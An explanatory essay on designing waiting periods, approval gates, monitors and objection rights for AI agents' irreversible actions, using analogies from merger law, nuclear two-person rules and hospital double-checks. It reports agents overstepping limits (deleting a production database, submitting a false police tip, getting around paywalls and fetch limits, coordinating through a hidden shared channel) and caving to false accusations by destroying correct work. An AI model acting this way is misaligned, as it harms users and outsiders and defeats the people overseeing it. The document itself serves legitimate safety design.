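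A hold-separate order does something similar after a purchase by requiring the buyer to let the acquired company operate independently. In 2021 Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, completed its purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail under independent managers, barred the companies from sharing most confidential information and required Illumina to keep funding Grail. The order kept a later separation possible, and Illumina spun Grail off in June 2024.

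The order was expensive for Illumina, which had to pay for a company it was not allowed to run. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the merger, and the Commission withdrew its decisions, including a €432 million fine for closing the deal early. Grail was independent again by then. A partial freeze does less damage than a full one if the objection is wrong, but a partial freeze that lasts three years can still decide the outcome.

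Many agent actions can be split in a similar way. An agent that has to pay a deposit on a house by 5 pm could put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it. The seller can see that the money is there, and somebody can check the seller's account number before the third party releases the money. This works only if the seller accepts a payment into escrow as meeting the deadline.

The operator could disconnect a database immediately and destroy the data later. System administrators call this a scream test, because anyone who still needs the system will soon complain. It brings out objections that an email might not. But if the deletion is a mistake, disconnecting a live database causes an immediate outage, which was much of what happened to PocketOS. Leaving the database running avoids the outage but removes the most obvious warning, so users would have to learn about the deletion from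 the notice.

### Who gets the notice

US merger notifications are confidential and go to the two antitrust agencies, which have staff to read them. The European Commission also publishes the names of the companies and the industries involved, so that competitors and customers know about the merger and can comment. An authority doesn't need comments from the public if it knows enough to spot the problem itself. But when an agent is about to delete a shared folder, the administrator may not know which colleagues still need it, so the people who use the folder should be notified too.

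The notice should go to someone besides the person who gave the command, who presumably thinks the action is right. Railway emails the administrators, which is sensible unless the agent also manages their email. An agent like the one that cleared out Yue's inbox could archive the warning, so the notice should go somewhere the agent cannot change.

The person or agent that asked for the action also needs to be told that it is pending. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user saw that the volume was still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and ran it again several times. The repeated attempts were harmless, but an agent making the same mistake may try a more forceful method. The tool should return a message such as "scheduled for Sunday at 6 pm, not yet deleted".

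### What the notice has to contain

The companies that want a merger also write the notification, and they have reasons to make the merger look harmless. The DOJ alleged that the investment firm KKR altered documents in its notifications for eight deals, left out required documents for ten and failed to notify two. KKR denied wrongdoing but agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier penalty under the Act, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). The settlement was still before the court in early December. The European Commission is also pursuing KKR on suspicion of giving incorrect or misleading information about another deal, according to Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review*.

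An agent can write an inaccurate notice without any motive to mislead. Abdelwahab points out that agents often don't understand the difference between production and staging. If the PocketOS agent had described its own action, it might well have said it was deleting a test volume, and an administrator would have had no reason to object.

The software should therefore write the notice from the command and its own records. For a deletion, the administrator needs to know:

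- the name of the volume, whether it is in production and when somebody last used it
- what else will disappear with it, such as backups
- which agent asked for the deletion, on whose behalf and for what stated reason
- when the data will be gone for good, and how to stop that

The notice should include the agent's reason for the action, because an odd reason is a warning sign, but should label it as the agent's own account. Under EU merger law, the Commission can revoke an approval that rests on incorrect information from one of the companies. An agent's operator could similarly restart the waiting period, before the action runs, whenever the notice has named the wrong target or left out something important.

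A longer notice is not always better. In February 2025, the US agencies introduced a more demanding merger form, which they said helped them spot problems within the first 30 days. A federal court struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to accepting the old form while they appealed. They still consider the old form inadequate, but in March 2026 they asked the public how a new one could place less of a burden on harmless deals. Someone who gets ten agent notices a day would also benefit from short ones.

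### How long the wait should be

The wait only has to be long enough for somebody to see the notice, work out whether the action is wrong and object, because the freeze gives time to settle the matter. A 30-day wait can therefore work for mergers that take a year to investigate.

Seeing the notice is often the slowest part of objecting. Railway's 48-hour waiting period includes weekends, so a deletion scheduled at 6 pm on a Friday becomes final at 6 pm on Sunday. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. The EU counts its deadlines in working days, as does the UK's eight-day standstill for public contracts. An office that closes at weekends should probably count its agents' waiting periods the same way. A hospital or an online shop with somebody on call all night could manage with a few hours.

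Waiting has drawbacks even for a deletion. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user had deleted a service running OpenClaw, the agent that Yue used, and wanted to install it again. The user could not, because the old volume still counted against the account's storage limit for 48 hours. Letting the user end the waiting period early would have solved this. But ending it early has to require something the agent does not have, such as a fresh login by a person, or the agent could skip the wait itself.

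The total delay also grows quickly with the number of actions that wait. If an agent needs 100 tool calls for a task, and each has to wait 48 hours before the next can begin, the task takes 200 days. If only irreversible calls wait, and they make up 0.8% of calls as in Anthropic's sample, the average delay per 100 calls falls to about 38 hours. That is still long for a task that would otherwise take an afternoon, and an email that a user wants sent today would still wait 48 hours.

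Unlike merger notifications, which the FTC and the DOJ employ people to read, an agent's notices go to somebody with other work to do. Suppose one scheduled deletion in 1,000 is a mistake and the administrators notice half of these in time. They then catch one mistake for every 2,000 waits. At $1 per wait, that is $2,000 per mistake caught, which is reasonable for a company's customer records but far too much for a folder of temporary files. If the temporary folders produce so many notices that the administrators stop reading them, the waiting period no longer protects the customer records either.

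## Requiring a second person's consent

Under a two-person rule, an unread request leaves the action blocked, because two qualified people have to consent and neither can act alone.

The US armed forces apply this rule to nuclear weapons. Anyone working on a weapon must have a second authorised person present who knows the task well enough to notice a wrong step. In Minuteman missile control centres, two officers have to turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The officers check only whether a launch order is genuine, not whether it is wise, and the president can give the order alone. Even a strict second check therefore protects only against the errors that the second person is assigned to find.

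The Minuteman system also allowed objections. During the Cold War, commands from two control centres would have launched the missiles immediately. A command from only one would have started a timer, and another crew could have cancelled the launch before the timer ran out.

Banks use the two-person rule for large payments. One employee enters the payment, another approves it, and the software rejects an approval from whoever entered it. But software can check only that it received two valid logins, not that two people used them. The thieves who took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 had the logins of staff with authority to create and approve payment messages. An agent that finds a colleague's access token on disk could similarly both request an action and approve it.

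Real people can also make the same mistake together. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Three people had to approve the payment, and all three misunderstood the same setting in the bank's software, so Citibank sent nearly $900 million of its own money. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the bank took two years to win the case on appeal.

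### One person and one machine

An approval gate is roughly a two-person rule with a machine as one of the two. The agent proposes an action, and the software runs it only after a person approves it. Unlike under a strict two-person rule, the person can usually still act without the agent. The approver is also often the person who set the task, and so may not review the proposed action independently.

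GitHub, where programmers store and review code, has a coding agent called Copilot that submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked for the work does not count, so somebody else has to approve the change.

Since September 2026, GitHub administrators have been able to let Copilot's reviews count as required approvals, either everywhere or only for certain files (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default. With it on, a project that requires one approval can accept a change that no second person has read. But Copilot's approval, like a human reviewer's, lapses if anyone alters the code afterwards. Any approval gate needs this rule, because otherwise an agent could get approval for one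 command and then run another.

The user normally approves individual commands. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can use. Users can choose whether Codex must get their approval before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files.

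Browser agents act on live websites, often while logged in as the user, so their makers treat some actions more strictly. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes modes in which a user can approve each action, leave the review to software or skip approvals. In every mode, the agent needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information, and it may not make purchases even if the user agrees. One version of the guide bars permanent deletion, while the other allows it with explicit permission.

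*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Google's agent in the Chrome browser tries to pause before payments and messages, then asks for permission or leaves the final step to the user. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action, so text planted in a web page cannot influence it directly. Google Cloud has since described the same critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature. The pause is a weaker safeguard than a bank's dual control, because the agent won't pause if it doesn't recognise that an action requires it.

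### Do second checks catch mistakes?

The best evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of the practice. Ten were observational, two were randomised trials and one was a randomised trial in a simulation. Of the three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference and one measured only whether nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

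Any benefit from double-checking may be small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a double-check and 2.98 with a single check. That is about one error avoided for every 1,160 double-checks.

Observations at a Sydney children's hospital in 2016 suggest a reason. Observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of those doses, hospital policy required a second nurse to check independently, without hearing from the first nurse what to expect. This happened for only 36 doses, or 1%. For another 92.5%, a second nurse checked after the first had shared information such as the name of the drug.

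Errors were about equally common with the required check (72 per 100 doses) and without it (71 per 100). These rates are high because they include any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. Only 231 doses had no check or an incomplete one, so the comparison is imprecise. Since almost nobody checked independently, the figures are also weak evidence about whether independent checks work. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which adds up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

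When policy left the decision to the nurses, they asked for a second check on 416 of 1,577 doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. The difference remained after adjustment for the patients, nurses and working conditions, though the doses nurses chose to check may have differed in some way the adjustment missed. People may check more carefully when they have a doubt than when a rule makes them check everything.

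Simulation experiments also had mixed results. In one simulation with deliberate errors, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check found the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who did not have to. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reported 29 errors that nurses could have caught when they double-checked the drug, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step without noticing that it was wrong.

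*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses don't double-check. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were scarce but still recommended independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since a hospital that requires a second check on most doses is unlikely to get independent ones.

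### Approving by reflex

Coding agents can ask for consent far more often than nurses do. Anthropic earlier found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures do not prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have taken more care with their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces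 these prompts. But even if real users refused such commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

The product is auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, compared with about 16 at their average rate. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, as the three Citibank employees did. Requiring both to consent would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

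Unlike a primed nurse, the classifier cannot be swayed by a persuasive explanation from the agent, because it sees the user's messages and the proposed command but not the agent's reasoning. Even so, in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

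OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrated it with 10,000 actions in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 requests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it is not meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

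Many users were already avoiding the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command that began with "python", and such a command can do almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

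People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but a user who rejects a plan has at least read some of it.

### A model of a tired reviewer

If each extra request makes a reviewer less attentive, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain capacity, C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%. After ℓ requests, the chance is:

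r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer still catches everything after 25 requests, half after 50 and a fifth from 65 onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a software guard had scored for risk. The guard sends the riskier actions to the reviewer and lets the rest run. At a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. As the number of requests increases, safety rises and then falls.

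This curve comes from a model in which Turan assumed how fast reviewers tire. If they did not tire, the model would give no reason to make fewer requests. No human reviewed anything, and even the reviewers who disagreed about which actions were risky were AI personas. Turan presents the curve as a reason to run a study with people.

Anthropic's testers did get worse as the prompts piled up, so their results allow a rough check with real people. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands when there are few prompts and 5% when there are many. A short list of prompts then catches more than a complete one, provided that it contains at least 30% of the dangerous commands. Most guards could probably manage that. But a reviewer who catches 17% is still a poor last line of defence. (Someone could also overload a reviewer on purpose, which comes up later.)

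### When everyone is responsible

Adding approvers can make each one less careful. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people were slower to help in an emergency when they thought others had also noticed it. This effect is called diffusion of responsibility, and critics of double-checking in hospitals have warned that it can occur among nurses too.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found it in AI agents. They had either one agent or a team write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. In each team, one agent managed the project and eight others each wrote a part.

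The teams' software caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 with two other models, but only 1 to 5 with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

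Srinivasan and colleagues also put approval gates inside the teams, so an agent could not finish its part until a reviewer approved it. They tried separate reviewers, agents that reviewed one another, and a manager that reviewed everything. They then tried all three again with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these gates reliably closed the gap.

The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead and have the manager document the safety requirements. The lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, so the experiment does not show that naming one approver would be enough. The experiment also used only Claude models. But it gives some reason to make one named person answerable for an action's consequences, instead of collecting approvals from several people who each looked at part of it.

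### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action.

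Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, is an exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The two people's consent is needed only before somebody acts on a match, not for each search, which keeps the number of checks down. But requiring people to verify a match separately does not ensure that their checks are independent, as the Sydney hospital's experience shows.

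The original text of the Act applied these rules, including the two-person check, from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2, 2027 for this group of high-risk systems.

Many agents fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent", so the rules depend on what a system does and whom it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent generally isn't, even if it can delete a company's database. The paper also found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

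### When to require a yes

Requiring a second person's consent usually takes more attention than a waiting period. In the earlier example of scheduled deletions, each wait cost $1, and the company spent $2,000 for each mistake it caught. If someone has to review every deletion at $5 each, that figure rises to $10,000. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 5% of the mistakes instead of half, it rises to $100,000. The testers caught about 5% late in their sessions.

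The number of requests has to stay small. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share in Anthropic's sample, requiring consent only for those produces eight requests a day, which a person can read properly. The approver also needs a way to check each request without relying on the agent's description, such as opening the backup or calling the recipient of a payment on a known number.

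Finally, the action has to be able to wait, because silence will block it. These considerations suggest different rules for different actions:

| Pending action | Suggested rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the only copy of important data | Required yes from someone who did not set the task | It is rare and permanent, and it can usually wait |
| Paying a large sum to a new recipient | Required yes after a separate check of the account | The recipient may not return the money |
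| Sending confidential data outside the company | Required yes | Nobody can make the recipient forget it |
| Deleting data that has a working backup | Right to object | Somebody can restore it, and its users know best whether they need it |
| Sending a routine email | Right to object, if anything | There are too many to review, and a correction usually fixes a mistake |
| Filing a document shortly before a deadline | Right to object, with a quick decision | A missing approval would lose the filing |

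A right to object is still useful after someone has approved one of the first three actions. The approver, like the administrator who gets a deletion notice, may not know who else still needs the data, and nobody asked those people for consent.

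## Whose objection counts and what it must show

If an objection can suspend an agent's action, the agent's designer must decide whose objections to accept. Lawyers call the right to bring a complaint standing, and courts usually deny it to people who have no stake in the dispute, however good their arguments are. The designer must also decide how much evidence to require, because the people with the most to lose may be the least able to prove anything.

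The likely objectors are the user who set the task, the operator that runs the agent, an outsider the action affects, an automated monitor, and another agent.

| Objector | Knows best | Often doesn't know | Might gain from a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the agent was supposed to do | Who else depends on the data or account | Usually little, since the delay holds up the user's own task |
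| Operator | The systems, the backups and the organisation's rules | Why the user wants the action | Protection from blame, and sometimes money |
| Affected outsider | What the action would do to them | That the action is pending at all | Whatever the action would cost them |
| Automated monitor | Every command, as the agent issues it | Facts that are not in the logs | Nothing, though its maker may prefer false alarms to misses |
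| Another agent | Its own work, which the action may disrupt | Much of what the acting agent doesn't know either | An advantage for its own task |

The user has the simplest claim, because the agent acts on the user's authority. Yue gave no reasons when she tried to save her inbox, and a user who types "stop" should not need any. But the software has to verify that the message came from the user, because an email or web page the agent reads can contain text made to look like the user's instructions.

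The operator can usually switch the agent off anyway, and may know something the user doesn't, such as that last night's backup failed. But its interests can differ from the user's. A hosting company that charges for storage earns a little more each day a deletion is on hold, so a customer should at least be able to find out why the company stopped it.

An outsider's interest in a delay is often more obvious. If an agent is about to send somebody a final demand for an unpaid bill, that person gains from a delay whether or not the bill is right. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a bad reason to ignore the objection, since the recipient may be the only one who knows that the money went to an old account number. People with nothing at stake rarely bother to check. (A designer can also discourage frivolous objections with fees or bonds, which come up later.)

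A monitor is the only objector on the list that can read every command in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that the company built for its own tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. As in an automatic suspension, the classifier's objection takes effect before anyone has judged it, but the task is cancelled instead of frozen. Cancelling is fine for a test, which the company can run again, but a customer whose agent was halfway through moving a database would probably prefer a freeze.

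Another agent's objection can be useful when the two agents' work conflicts, for example when one is about to delete a table that the other is still reading. But agents can also stop things for reasons of their own. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) recounts an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared communication channel and adopted their own conventions for assigning, holding, vetoing and stopping work. Some risked failing their own tasks for collective projects.

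One way to limit this is to give an agent no standing of its own. It could object wherever the person it works for could, and its objection would count as that person's. Somebody who runs a thousand agents would then have only one objection to a given action.

### The police who never knew

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed several cases in which Claude had done things on other people's websites and servers that nobody intended. In one, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

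The model filled in and submitted the form late in the evening of July 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the tip mentioned seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

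Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, more than ten weeks later (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026)). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7 (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

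The tip did little harm, but mostly by luck. A detective who received it might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. Almost anyone in the police department would have objected to the submission, but they didn't know it was pending and had no way to reach whoever was running the agent. Anthropic was effectively both the user and the operator, so two of the five possible objectors were the same company, and nobody there noticed.

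One of the other cases involved a software flaw on a university's server (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). In another, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. The fee was a refusal of access to anyone who had not paid, so the agency had in effect objected in advance, and Claude worked around that objection. Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence" and says that it accounts for most of the cases. Letting outsiders object therefore achieves little if the agent treats their refusal as another obstacle to the task.

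Claude had used URL-shortening services, which turn long web addresses into short ones, to get around limits on what it could fetch. One outsider, the operator of one of these services, complained to Anthropic, but only after Claude had used the service.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. As Rijo points out, its report does not give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell how common such actions are. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Its new tools blocked all the cases in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

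### Giving outsiders a way to object

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways Congress can oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by examining some of what the agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain, and responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms often work better, partly because the people affected by a decision notice problems that an inspector would miss.

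Anthropic's review of its transcripts was a patrol, and it found the false tip ten weeks late. For the police to raise a fire alarm, they would have needed advance notice of the submission and a contact who could stop it. An agent could provide the contact by identifying its operator whenever it fills in a form. Advance notice is harder to provide, because an agent about to report a fraud should not warn the suspect first, and an agent about to publish an article cannot find everyone the article might hurt.

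Some outsiders already have a legal right to object, such as the right under European data-protection law to object to certain uses of personal data. But they can't object to an action they don't know about.

When outsiders cannot object themselves, someone has to object for them. A website's owner could publish a notice that a form is for human witnesses only, and the agent's software could treat the notice as an objection whenever the agent is about to submit that form. This would have worked for the police form if the police had thought to publish a notice beforehand. Or the operator could use a monitor to freeze any submission to a police force, court or emergency service until an employee has read it. The employee would know less about the case than the police, but could easily see that the agent had not witnessed anything.

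### What happens when a reviewer can overrule an agent

Once an objector has standing, the designer has to decide how much the objection must show. Ali tested two rules for this in an experiment where one AI model reviewed a proposed decision. Ali applied both rules to the same review, so any difference in the outcome came from the rule and not from the quality of the review.

Each task offered seven policies and described seven imaginary people, who each had an ideal policy. One of the seven was protected, and no acceptable policy could be further than a set distance from that person's ideal. Among the policies that met this limit, the correct choice was the one with the smallest total distance from everyone's ideals, after weighting. A proposal could therefore be in one of three states:

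- correct, meaning that it was the best policy within the limit
- in violation, meaning that it broke the protected person's limit
- compliant but suboptimal, meaning that it met the limit but another permitted policy was better

Broad override replaced the proposal with the reviewer's recommendation whenever the software could read the recommendation. The evidence gate did so only if the reviewer correctly showed, with figures, that the proposal broke the limit and the recommendation did not. Software checked the figures against the task, so asserting a violation was not enough.

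Ali ran 96 tasks in each state with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Under broad override, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with something worse. The evidence gate preserved all 96, which was guaranteed because a correct proposal breaks no limit, so the gate never lets anyone replace it. The experiment measured how much damage the gate prevented, which was a great deal for these reviewers. When a proposal did break the limit, the gate let through as many of the best replacements as broad override did.

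The gate also leaves compliant but suboptimal proposals unchanged, even when the reviewer has found a better policy. This drawback hardly mattered in the policy tasks, because the reviewers seldom found the best policy. Ali then ran a second set of tasks, in which the reviewer had to choose a package of public projects that kept within a budget, served enough of a protected group and produced the greatest benefit. The reviewers were much better at improving mediocre proposals in these tasks, but the gate kept their improvements from being used.

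| Task and reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled under broad override (of 96) | Suboptimal proposals it turned into the best one (of 96) | Gate does better if the share of correct proposals exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 6 | 6.6% |
| Projects, Qwen | 57 | 49 | 46.2% |
| Projects, Mistral | 39 | 84 | 68.3% |

The last column sets aside proposals that break a rule and asks how many of the others have to be correct before the gate produces more correct decisions than broad override. If p is the share that are correct, the gate comes out ahead when:

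p × (share of correct proposals spoiled) > (1 − p) × (share of suboptimal proposals improved)

For Mistral on the project tasks, broad override, in which the reviewer can change anything, spoiled 39 of 96 correct proposals and improved 84 of 96 suboptimal ones. A gate therefore does better only when p, the share of the agent's proposals that are correct, is above 84 ÷ (39 + 84), or 68.3%. An agent that usually gets things right should have a gate, but one that is usually mediocre might do better with broad override. This calculation treats every decision short of the best as equally bad. If breaking a rule is much worse than missing the best option, the gate looks better, because broad override also introduced violations into proposals that had none.

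The models were usually mediocre at the policy tasks when they wrote their own proposals. Qwen's proposals were correct in only 8 of 96 cases. With broad override, its reviewer corrected two wrong decisions but made seven of the eight correct ones wrong. With the gate, it corrected one wrong decision and made no correct decisions wrong.

### Letting the reviewer say nothing

The reviewer in this experiment always had to fill in a recommendation. That could be the original proposal, but requiring a recommendation tends to encourage changes. Ali therefore ran a follow-up on 48 of the policy tasks, in which the reviewer had to choose explicitly between keeping the proposal, replacing it, and escalating the decision if it could not verify which was better.

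Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, but it also retained 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, and three of its replacements broke the limit. Neither model escalated anything in 288 reviews. An option to pass doubtful cases to someone else is useless if the reviewer never reports doubt.

Asking for more evidence did not reliably help either. When Ali required one more figure in the review record, the share of Mistral's reviews of limit-breaking proposals that produced a compliant result fell from 100% to 85%. Across all three states, the software could no longer read 38 of Mistral's 288 responses. A designer who adds fields to an objection form may lose some good objections along with the bad ones.

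Both models are small and dated, and a leading model would probably spoil far fewer correct decisions. Software could also look up the answers to the tasks, which it can rarely do in a real dispute about whether to send an email. Ali warns that a gate depends on how its designer defines a violation. If the definition leaves out something important, the gate will reliably protect the wrong decisions.

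### Pausing instead of replacing

Ali's reviewers replaced decisions rather than only pausing them, as a freeze would. If the mistaken reviewers could only have paused decisions, all 85 correct proposals would still have existed when someone checked them.

A pause also avoids much of the drawbacks of the gate. A reviewer who thinks there is a better option could delay the action but not impose the alternative, and a decision-maker could then choose between the two. Ali suggests a similar hybrid, which nobody has tested yet, in which a reviewer can act alone on violations that software can verify but must refer other changes to a vote, a person or a more resource-intensive check.

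Two of Ali's findings still apply to a pause. A reviewer that contests nearly everything is disruptive even if it can only delay actions. If an agent makes eight correct, irreversible calls a day and a reviewer contests 85 in every 96, the reviewer will freeze about seven of them. The people who have to decide will soon approve by reflex, as Claude Code users did. And if the decision-maker simply accepts whatever the objector recommends, the pause has the same effect as broad override, only more slowly, and the correct decisions are still lost. The standard of evidence therefore matters most for cancelling or changing the action, and can be lower for pausing it.

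### Agents that give in to false accusations

Many agents have no way to freeze a pending action. When somebody complains about their work, they try to fix the work, often even if the complaint is wrong.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, the study of false accusations mentioned earlier, uses 365 tasks in six fields. In each, the agent either inherits correct work, along with saved evidence that supports it, or does the work itself and verifies it. Then a false claim that this work caused a later problem appears in a message, a file or some other part of the project, without naming a remedy. The agent can find good reasons to think the work is right, but the fact that would settle the matter is in a system it cannot reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

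In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. The project's records show that somebody approved the certificate, and there is no replacement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the certificate's link to the site after recognising that this would disable secure connections. The benchmark measures the damage by replaying 60 secure connections to the site, which work only if the link is intact. Three other models given the same evidence kept the link and asked the certificate's provider to check.

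Fourteen models took the test in Anthropic's Claude Code, and they damaged correct work in anywhere from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). Better reasoning did not fully prevent the damage. Claude Opus 5 caused it in 19.7% of its runs, and in more than half of those it had already cited the evidence that the work was right. Accusations from someone in authority led to more damage than other kinds of pressure. Agents were also especially likely to give in when the accusation was in the project's own files. In 39.7% of those runs, they accepted it and made the destructive change.

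The study then tried three remedies on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3:

| Remedy | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule that the agent needs new, checkable evidence before it reverses verified work | 13.2% |
| A gate that withholds destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time | 11.9% |
| The same gate, switched on only when the recent transcript looks like a mistaken confession | 10.8% |

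The gate on irreversible actions produced the cut of about 72%. The written rule did almost as well and is easy to add because it is only text. But the software can drop text when it summarises a long conversation, as it did with Yue's instruction to wait. A gate outside the model works whether or not the text stays in the model's context.

Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have got a perfect score. The study therefore doesn't measure how many justified corrections the gate would have held up, and in ordinary work many complaints are justified. Letting the user confirm a second time should limit the disruption, since a user with a real complaint can repeat it.

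### Why an objection should not reverse anything

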